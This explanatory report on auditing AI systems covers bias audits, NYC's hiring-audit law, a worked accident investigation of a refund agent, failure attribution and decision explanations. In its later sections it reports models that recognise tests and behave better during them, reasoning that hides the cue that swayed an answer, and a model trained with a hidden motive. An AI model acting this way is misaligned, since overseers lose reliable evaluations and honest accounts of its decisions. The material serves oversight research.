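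Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to. The DWP, for example, had little data on most protected groups when it tested its advances model. An auditor can guess ethnicity from names and postcodes, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the auditor puts 20 per cent of each into the other, a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. Detecting it takes nearly three times as many people as it would if every person were in the right group.

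Frequent updates also make auditing difficult. An audit of Waymo's software on 19 August 2025 would have been out of date the next day. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who wanted rules on when a single certificate is enough and when a system needs continuous checks. The rules would also have to settle who can suspend approval after an update. Repeating a fixed set of tests on every release would partly help, but developers who know the tests may, even unintentionally, improve the scores more than the system.

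The same version can also behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and ten runs will miss it 60 per cent of the time. In a paired test, this variation can look like bias. The auditor can send the same application twice to measure how often the answer changes by chance, and compare that with how often it changes when the name is different. Jenkins and colleagues add that agents behave differently when linked to other agents, as happened in Vaid's experiments.

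Some models also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of this than in an earlier model. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it normally behaves. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but a language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More realistic tests help, and so does examining records of the model's ordinary work. A simple risk score like Smart Check doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated from the same 15 inputs whoever is using it.

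### New York's hiring-audit law

An audit can also fail because the system's owner decides whether it takes place. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has recently tested the tools for bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one in that category. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. The law also covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgment, and in practice employers decide whether their tools do.

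*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover their tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The audit described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for businesses, reports that the city department responsible had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed. These were potential violations, and one company may account for several, but the difference still suggests that the department's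 checks were of little use.

The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state audit also found inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement, and that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

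Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because employers who tell applicants nothing are the most likely to escape notice. The department could instead pick employers at random and ask them and their software suppliers which tools they use.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that a later state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how many tools the report missed.

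## How the cause of an accident is reconstructed

A system can pass an audit and still cause an accident. Investigators then start from one known event and work backwards.

In an invented example, an online shop uses a software agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, queries an eligibility service, and pays if the service returns "yes". The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. At 5.40 on a Monday afternoon, an engineer testing a new web form turns on a test flag, a setting that makes the eligibility service return "yes" for every order, and forgets to turn it off. By 9.10 the next morning, when a finance clerk notices, the agent has paid all 400 requests that arrived overnight. Only 90 met the rules. The other 310, at an average of £50, cost the shop £15,500.

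### From the trace to the cause

The investigator first saves the trace and the exact version of everything that was running, including the model, its instructions, the surrounding code and the settings. The shop has to turn the flag off quickly, but if nobody copies the settings first, the repair destroys the best evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the accident's causes.

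A model's name may not identify the version, because a provider can update the model without changing its name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the Act points towards a need for proof of which version was running but does not yet define what would count as proof.

Investigators then combine the records of the agent, the eligibility service, the payment company and the settings into one timeline. The clocks used for these records may differ. If the payment company's clock is two minutes slow, payments can seem to come before the approvals that caused them. At the shop, the first improper refund went out at 5.43, three minutes after the flag changed. This timing makes the flag change a possible cause but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

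To test the suspicion, the investigator replays the event by giving the saved version of the agent the same inputs. The tools have to return their stored replies, since a live payment tool would pay the customers twice. This works until the agent does something new, such as asking the customer a question, because no stored reply exists and the investigator has to make one up.

The investigator then changes one factor at a time. Suppose a customer wanted a refund for a coat bought 14 months earlier. The agent pays the refund in 19 of 20 replays with the flag on, and in none with the flag off and everything else the same. With the flag on and a newer model, it pays in 14 of 20. The flag had the larger effect, although a model that checked the purchase date more reliably would have reduced the loss.

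The last step is to ask why the organisation allowed one engineer to change a live setting alone, and why nobody noticed for more than 15 hours.

Each step depends on records that somebody decided to keep before the accident:

| Step | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | A stored trace and an identifier for each version |
| Build a timeline | Synchronised clocks and a log of who changed which setting |
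| Replay the event | The model's full inputs, the tools' replies, the settings that control randomness, and a model that still runs |
| Change one factor | An isolated copy of the whole system |
| Examine the organisation | Approvals, earlier complaints and the assumptions behind the design |

People often forget to record the assumptions behind a design. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of a book by Nancy Leveson, notes that accidents often follow a change that violates the assumptions of the original safety analysis. The shop's designers assumed that a yes from the eligibility service meant it had checked the order. If they had written this down, the engineer who added the test flag might have seen the problem.

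A model's outputs can vary from run to run, so one replay that goes well proves little. Repeated replays can show that the flag raised the rate of improper payments from zero to about 95 per cent, but they cannot show exactly what happened inside the model on the Monday night.

If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator can't run these tests, and replaying the event with its successor only shows how the successor behaves. The trace still records what the agent received and did, and the shop can still test the flag on the eligibility service, which is ordinary software. But nobody can find out whether the old model would have refused the coat refund if its instructions had been clearer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers set up secure access for investigators, who may need the same model version and running conditions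 after a severe incident.

### Accidents as failures of control

Traditional accident analysis looks for a chain of failures, such as a valve that sticks, an alarm that doesn't sound and an operator who reacts too late. Nothing in the refund system broke. The eligibility service confirmed eligibility because the flag was on, and the payment company carried out valid instructions. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software typically causes losses this way, by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

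Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A system must stay within limits called safety constraints. At the shop, one constraint is that refunds go out only when the rules allow them. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. Its actions depend on its process model, which is the information it has about the current state of the process.

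A thermostat is a simple controller. If someone mounts its sensor beside a sunny window, the thermostat registers a warm room and turns off the heating while people at the other end are cold. Every part works, but the thermostat's process model is wrong because the feedback is misleading. An investigator who uses STAMP therefore looks for missing or misleading feedback as well as broken parts.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this model to a past accident. The chapter on CAST in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* starts with the chain of events, then defines the system and its hazards and sets out the control structure (who or what was supposed to control what). The analysis begins with the physical process and moves up through the levels of control. At each level, the investigator asks what the controller was responsible for, what information it had, and why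 its actions seemed reasonable at the time. The last question guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge people by what only became clear afterwards.

For the refunds, the analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pay only refunds that the rules allow | Any sign that the "yes" came from a test setting |
| Payment software | Block suspicious payments | A running total, since it checked each payment separately |
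| Engineer | Turn the flag off after the test | A display of the test flags active on the live system |
| Finance department | Notice unusual spending | Any figures before the next morning |
| Head of engineering | Decide who may change live settings | News of two earlier flags that staff had left on and quietly turned off |

"The model erred" is a partly true but poor summary of this accident. The agent had the purchase date and the 30-day rule, and it issued the refund anyway. But a manager who accepts that summary will probably buy a newer model or add a stern sentence to the instructions, and the newer model still refunded the coat in 14 of 20 replays. The control analysis suggests repairs that don't depend on the model. A cap of 150 refunds a night would have prevented 250 of the 400 payments, and switching test flags off automatically after an hour would have prevented most of them.

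Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest is what happened, here the improper payments. The second is the conditions that led directly to it, such as the forgotten flag. The highest is why the organisation allowed those conditions, and fixing problems at this level prevents the widest range of accidents. If the head of engineering starts to hear about forgotten flags, the shop may also avoid accidents unrelated to refunds.

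CAST has weaknesses. An investigator can always find one more control that would have helped, and a long list of missing controls can leave nobody clearly responsible. Deciding which missing controls mattered takes judgment, so two teams may produce different lists. Leveson acknowledges that scientific evaluations of the new tools and comparisons with traditional ones are only beginning. CAST still seems better suited to software agents than a search for a broken part, because many of their accidents involve parts that worked as designed.

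### Finding the faulty step automatically

When several agents work together, a trace can run to more than 100 steps and take a long time to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could do the reading instead. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total.

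The researchers had GPT-4o read each log all at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, and was correct 53.5 per cent of the time. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was correct only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. They were more useful for spotting patterns across many failures. In one system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

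Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used earlier results, then trace each suspected error to its source and its later effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a table with the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but a second agent left it out when comparing two rankings. The system then answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison, not the final answer, as the source of the error.

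On Who&When, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of failures and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The same newer model found the step in 17.9 per cent when it read each whole log at once, so most of the improvement in finding the step seems to come from the method rather than the newer model.

Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably because of this gap. They collected 220 new failures with complete traces and working copies of the systems. Their best method for reading traces found the right step in 17 per cent of cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30 per cent when given the complete traces.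 Replaying the suspected steps took a lot of extra work and raised this only to 33 per cent.

Scores are higher on a newer collection, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the collection's makers produced 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed, so the true cause is known. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300. But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in 310 of 311 runs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says, is almost always right on those runs.

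Models that Xu and Gao trained on those runs scored at least 99.7 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses general models that were not trained on the answers, so this flaw probably doesn't explain its score. A company should still test any such tool on natural failures before relying on it.

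A failure may not have a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. Rather than pick one step, the paper ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them, which gives engineers a sensible order for checking them.

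The cause can also lie outside the agents. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The refund accident would be hard for these tools to diagnose. If the trace doesn't include the flag, a program that has to name a step will name the agent's payment, which only adds a step number to the "model erred" explanation.

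### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would give the exact model and system version, the settings needed to replay the incident, the tools the agent could use and what each allowed it to do, with private details removed from any logs. Developers would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. They would also record how the agent got access to each tool. At PocketOS, that record would have included the token the agent found in an unrelated file.

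They sort causes into three groups: system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and "cognitive errors" such as overlooking an input. They stress that the last label does not imply a human-like mind. The refund accident combines a misleading tool reply with an overlooked purchase date. None of the groups obviously covers the head of engineering, so a report that used only these headings could leave out the causes at the top of an organisation that CAST is used to find.

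*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what reports should contain after an attack on an agent. Its list includes everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, whose identity it used for each action, and how much freedom it had in practice as well as by design. The paper calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, because a compromised agent might alter them. It also warns that someone could attack a company's system just to force the company to disclose secrets in the resulting report.

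Complete logs conflict with privacy. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent capable of a catastrophic error has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest giving different people access to different layers of the record, with separate rules for routine data and evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. If an accident came to light after six weeks, investigators might have no record to examine.

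EU law requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues think even this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The law also does not specify that logs must cover tool calls or memory.

### Who collects incidents, and what they miss

Independent investigators produce the most thorough accounts. The NTSB has made both Waymo and the Austin school district parties to its school bus investigation, so both can contribute what they know, but the board determines the probable cause. It also had video of the event, so it did not have to rely only on the company's description. Such investigations are slow, though, and the board covers only transport, so it would not investigate a deleted database.

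Public databases cover many more events in much less detail. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles, which rarely include a trace or a model version. Ezell and colleagues discuss two crashes involving the same kind of self-driving car, one after the car braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could easily file both under the same technical cause, although the two faults need different repairs.

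The number of entries is also a poor measure of safety. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital, after allowing for the growth of the AI sector. Niu suggests that efficient organisations deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. But they may just have fewer failures, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

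Mandatory reporting should reveal cases that never reach the news, but American laws set a high threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe, such as harm to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of damage, so the 400 refunds would fall far below the threshold.

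Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, which include keeping logs, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. On paper, the duty to report therefore starts well before the duty to keep logs. The researchers recommend learning from European aviation, which requires people to report incidents and protects them from punishment when they do.

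Even if the definition of an incident includes discrimination, most reports will be about accidents, because people can only report what they notice. An accident has a date and usually a victim who complains, while applicants rejected by a biased hiring model rarely know they have anything to report. The provider may never check for bias, and journalists have little to write about until someone has compared the model's decisions across groups.

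Even when an incident database includes a subtle injustice, the entry may understate its importance. The American health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were could be counted as one incident, the same as an agent that deleted one company's files.

Evidence of unequal treatment is also easier to lose than evidence of an accident. After an accident, an investigator needs the record of one event and has a reason to save it. Detecting unequal treatment requires thousands of records of ordinary decisions, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have lost most of them because it saw no reason to keep them.

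Jenkins and colleagues argue that discriminatory outcomes should count as breaches even when an agent has completed its task and nobody has broken into it. To apply this, a regulator could require companies to compare outcomes between groups at fixed intervals and report any gap above a set size as an incident, even if nobody has complained.

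## Whether an explanation of a single decision can be trusted

Comparing groups can show that a system treats one of them worse, but a woman whose benefit claim has been sent to an investigator wants to know about her own claim. She might ask which facts about her raised her score, what difference in her case would have prevented the investigation, or whether those facts are a good reason to investigate anyone. People call an answer to any of these questions an "explanation", so an organisation can answer one and appear to have answered all three.

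### One score, two explanations

Suppose the woman's score is 0.70 and the city investigates every claim above 0.56. Two factors raised her score: she has moved house three times in two years (A), and she reported a change in income late (B). The model would score otherwise identical claims like this:

| Factors present | Score | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | No |
| A only (moves) | 0.40 | No |
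| B only (late report) | 0.50 | No |
| Both | 0.70 | Yes |

Factor A adds 0.10 alone and factor B adds 0.20 alone, but together they add 0.40. The extra 0.10 appears only when both are present, so it isn't obvious which factor should get the credit. Shapley values are one way to assign it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains among players who cooperate in a game. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's contribution across those orders.

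If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.40, a contribution of 0.10. If it comes after B, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, a contribution of 0.20. The average is 0.15. B contributes 0.20 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its average is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.40, which is exactly the gap between her score and that of a claim with neither factor. (Two factors have only two orders. Fifteen inputs, the number in Amsterdam's model, have about 1.3 trillion, so software normally uses a sample or a shortcut.)

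A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Without A, the woman's score would have been 0.50, and without B it would have been 0.40. Both are below 0.56, so removing either factor would have cleared her.

The late report mattered considerably more than the moves according to Shapley values, but removing either one would have cleared her according to the counterfactual method. Both results are correct, because Shapley values divide up the score regardless of the threshold, while a counterfactual depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. If the city lowered the threshold to 0.45, removing the moves would no longer clear her, but removing the late report still would. At 0.35, she would be cleared only if both were removed. The Shapley values would stay at 0.15 for the moves and 0.25 for the late report at either threshold.

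Neither calculation shows that it is fair to use A or B. Every number would be the same if A meant "born abroad" instead of "moved three times". To judge whether frequent moves are a good reason for an investigation, someone would have to check many other claims to find out whether people who move often make more errors, and whether most of them belong to one group. Someone must then decide whether any link between moving and errors justifies the burden on honest people who move often.

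Jenkins and colleagues argue that an explanation can satisfy the law only if it matches what the system really does and is tied to someone's duty or power to act on it.

### How a correct explanation can mislead

The example was easy because A and B could vary separately, but real inputs often overlap. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests models that sort short requests into categories. It removes one word at a time to see which words a decision depends on. In one Portuguese request, a single word accounted for almost all of the model's 99.7 per cent confidence. In another, which asked for notifications about calendar events, the confidence was 99.99 per cent and removing any one word made no difference. Each word looked irrelevant when tested alone because the remaining words were always enough for the same answer.

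Shapley values split credit among overlapping inputs. If ten inputs all indicate that somebody moves often, and any one of them is enough to raise the score by 0.40, each gets a value of only 0.04. A decision letter that lists the three largest factors might then leave out frequent moves.

Different versions of the method can also disagree about an input that the model ignores. For example, a model might give a score of 0.70 to people who move often and 0.30 to everyone else, whatever their nationality. If half of the applicants are migrants, and 50% of migrants and 10% of other applicants move often, the average score is 0.42 overall and 0.50 among migrants.

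Calculating Shapley values for a migrant who moves often requires a score for a migrant whose moves are unknown. If the software fills in the moves of applicants in general, that score is 0.42 and nationality's Shapley value is zero. If it uses the moves of other migrants instead, the score is 0.50 and nationality's value is 0.04. The zero accurately describes the model's arithmetic, while the 0.04 reflects that moving house is a proxy for nationality. An organisation accused of discrimination would presumably prefer to publish the result of the first method.

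There are usually too many counterfactuals for a single decision. A model with 15 inputs has 15 single inputs and 105 pairs that could be changed, and dozens of these changes might clear the same person. Some are useless to her because she can't make them, such as becoming ten years younger. Developers often have the software look for the smallest change, but somebody has to decide whether one house move is a smaller change than €500 in savings.

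This lets the organisation choose an explanation that looks innocent. The city could truthfully write to the woman that it would not have investigated her if she had reported her income on time, without mentioning her house moves. She would probably accept this, because late reporting sounds like her own fault. But if the model's use of house moves disadvantages migrants, the letter leaves out the part most worth challenging. Requiring organisations to list every change that would have cleared the person on its own would make this harder, though it would also make the letters longer.

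An organisation could also build a model to deceive explanation software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, demonstrated this with two popular tools. LIME and SHAP test a model on many altered versions of a case, which often don't resemble any real person. The researchers built a model that decided realistic cases by race alone but used a harmless input when a case looked artificial. The tools then often identified the harmless input as the main reason for a decision. A paired test that changed only race in realistic cases would have revealed the discrimination.

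### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use it instead of the model. If explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, someone who receives one cannot tell whether hers is among the 10 per cent that are wrong. Rudin wants organisations to use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

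One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. She reports that the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, the score that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed. COMPAS can use more than 100 pieces of information, and a typing error in one of them could easily go unnoticed. A defendant could apply the simpler rule by hand and would notice if the court had the wrong number of offences.

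Rudin argues that a readable model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one when each column of the data has a clear meaning, such as age or income, though many people assume otherwise. For many such problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

A readable model can still be unfair. Rudin's example treats young men differently from young women, and Amsterdam's explainable model flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants more often. Readability helps people object to a rule that explicitly uses sex, but it helps much less when the rule uses a proxy.

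Being able to see how a model works may also make people less alert to its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because they had more information to take in.

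Another objection is that some tasks seem to need a complex model. Nobody has written a short list of rules that lets a computer read a job application or hold a conversation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by changing each stage of a language model's training so that developers can measure the effect of removing each piece of the input, divide the output into contributions from separate concepts, and find similar training examples. Such a model would be useful, but its readability is much weaker than the kind Rudin means, because no applicant could work through it by hand. Removing one piece of the input at a time can also miss the effect of overlapping words, as it did with the calendar request.

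Rudin's case for readable models seems strong for a benefits score with 15 inputs. A public body that wants to use an opaque model there should first have to show that a readable one performs worse. For language models, people mostly have to rely on tests of the explanations.

### Whether a language model's stated reason is the real one

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, and like the PocketOS agent's apology, the text may have little to do with the cause. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, since it can at least influence the answer. Researchers test whether it includes the real reason by planting a cue, in four steps:

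1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer in the cue, since the cue presumably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the answer in the cue in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which they acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model.

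These percentages depend heavily on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. Young used two methods. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The second searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
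|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

One explanation for the difference on the professor's opinion is that a model might mention the professor, then present its answer as the result of its own analysis. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a stricter judge may not. The wording of the cue probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with the single judge, almost twice the figure from 2025, and Young thinks the more explicit cues are one likely reason. The model may also have changed in the meantime. A single percentage for the honesty of a model's reasoning would therefore be misleading.

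People affected by a decision often see only the model's final answer, which leaves out much more than its reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a cue and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to that cue. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers. A keyword search misses paraphrases and picks up some unrelated words, but these errors could hardly account for a gap this large. An organisation that keeps the reasoning and sends the applicant only the answer may be withholding the more informative part.

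### A loan and a sentence about religion

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to decisions about people, in loans, hiring and university admissions, rather than to multiple-choice questions. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the ratio of debt to income as a serious problem in the rejected application, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the approved one. It did not give religion as a reason in either response.

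Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, and they leave open whether a given influence is unfair. Most people would probably consider the influence of religion here unfair, but the same method also detected that Spanish fluency affected hiring decisions, and some jobs require Spanish.

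The 12.4 per cent figure may understate how honest the model's reasoning was. The researchers ran each version of an application only once, and a model's decision can vary by chance between runs. For example, the gap of 3.7 points would result if the decision differed in 250 of the 2,500 pairs, 171 times in favour of the minority religion and 79 times against. If the 79 were due to chance, then about 79 of the 171 probably were too, and religion made the difference in only about 92 pairs. In the rest, there was no influence of religion to report. The 31 responses that cited religion (12.4 per cent of 250) could then cover as many as a third of the cases where it mattered, which would still be a poor record.

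It also means that an applicant cannot tell from the overall pattern whether religion decided her loan, because her rejection might be one of the 92 or one of the others.

### Is leaving something out the same as lying?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A model makes so many calculations that a few paragraphs cannot include everything that influenced them. When they ran the cue test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning failed. They then tested the failures in two other ways. They replaced the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the failures that they could assess passed the unlearning test, so the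 written steps seemed to matter to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model tends to shorten its explanations rather than hide the cue. But even a model that mentioned the professor in only one attempt out of eight would have about an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in data tags or visual marks.

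A missing cue doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, so an engineer who wants to know whether a model used a sensible method can still learn something from the explanation. But a rejected applicant receives only one explanation, not 16. If it leaves out the factor that decided her case, it is of little use to her even if every sentence in it is true.

Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (Britain's AI Security Institute, December 2026).

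### What interpretability can add

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model processing text produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recover particular information from them. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes could identify which answer a cue had suggested, even though the written reasoning never mentioned the cue. But they could also do this when the model had not followed the cue. Finding an applicant's religion in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model used it in its decision.

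*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gets closer to detecting whether a model used a cue. The researchers train a probe on examples where they have compared the model's output with and without a cue, so they know whether the cue changed the output. The trained probe can then estimate a cue's influence on a new answer from a single run. This would suit an investigator who has only one decision to examine, provided somebody has already guessed which influence to look for.

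Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Karvonen and Marks located the activation patterns that represent race and gender inside several models and set them to a neutral midpoint while the models judged job applicants. The gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12 per cent, fell below 2.5 per cent in every case. An employer could rerun a disputed application this way and see whether the decision changes. Unlike swapping the applicant's name, this also reduces the influence of indirect clues, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. However, changing the activations could disturb something else the model uses, so a different decision would be strong evidence, but not proof, that race or gender affected the original one.

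Tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that produces ordinary sentences. Auditors tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. They discovered the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool, and less than 3 per cent of the time without it. Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes include details that never appeared in the conversation.

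Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this tool and two others on behaviour that nobody had planted. They first had an AI agent find odd responses and look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the code in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names were apparently the cause of the error.

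The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a response. The agent did no better with any of the three tools than when it could only read the conversation. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When an edit did change the response, the tool that writes sentences explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

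This result may differ from Anthropic's because the behaviour studied was different. A motive that developers have trained into a model can stand out in its activations because it doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas a cause already in the prompt would be expected to appear there. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read the activations but not change them, and they studied behaviour that an edit to the prompt could explain. Their result doesn't rule out that the tools help with harder questions, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

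For most disputed decisions, editing the input and rerunning the model many times is currently the better method. A complete investigation by the agent cost about $1 to $2, which a bank could easily afford for a contested loan. If the model approved an application in 12 of 30 runs as written and in 27 of 30 with the sentence about religion changed, the applicant would have good evidence that the sentence affected her own case, whatever reasons the model had given.

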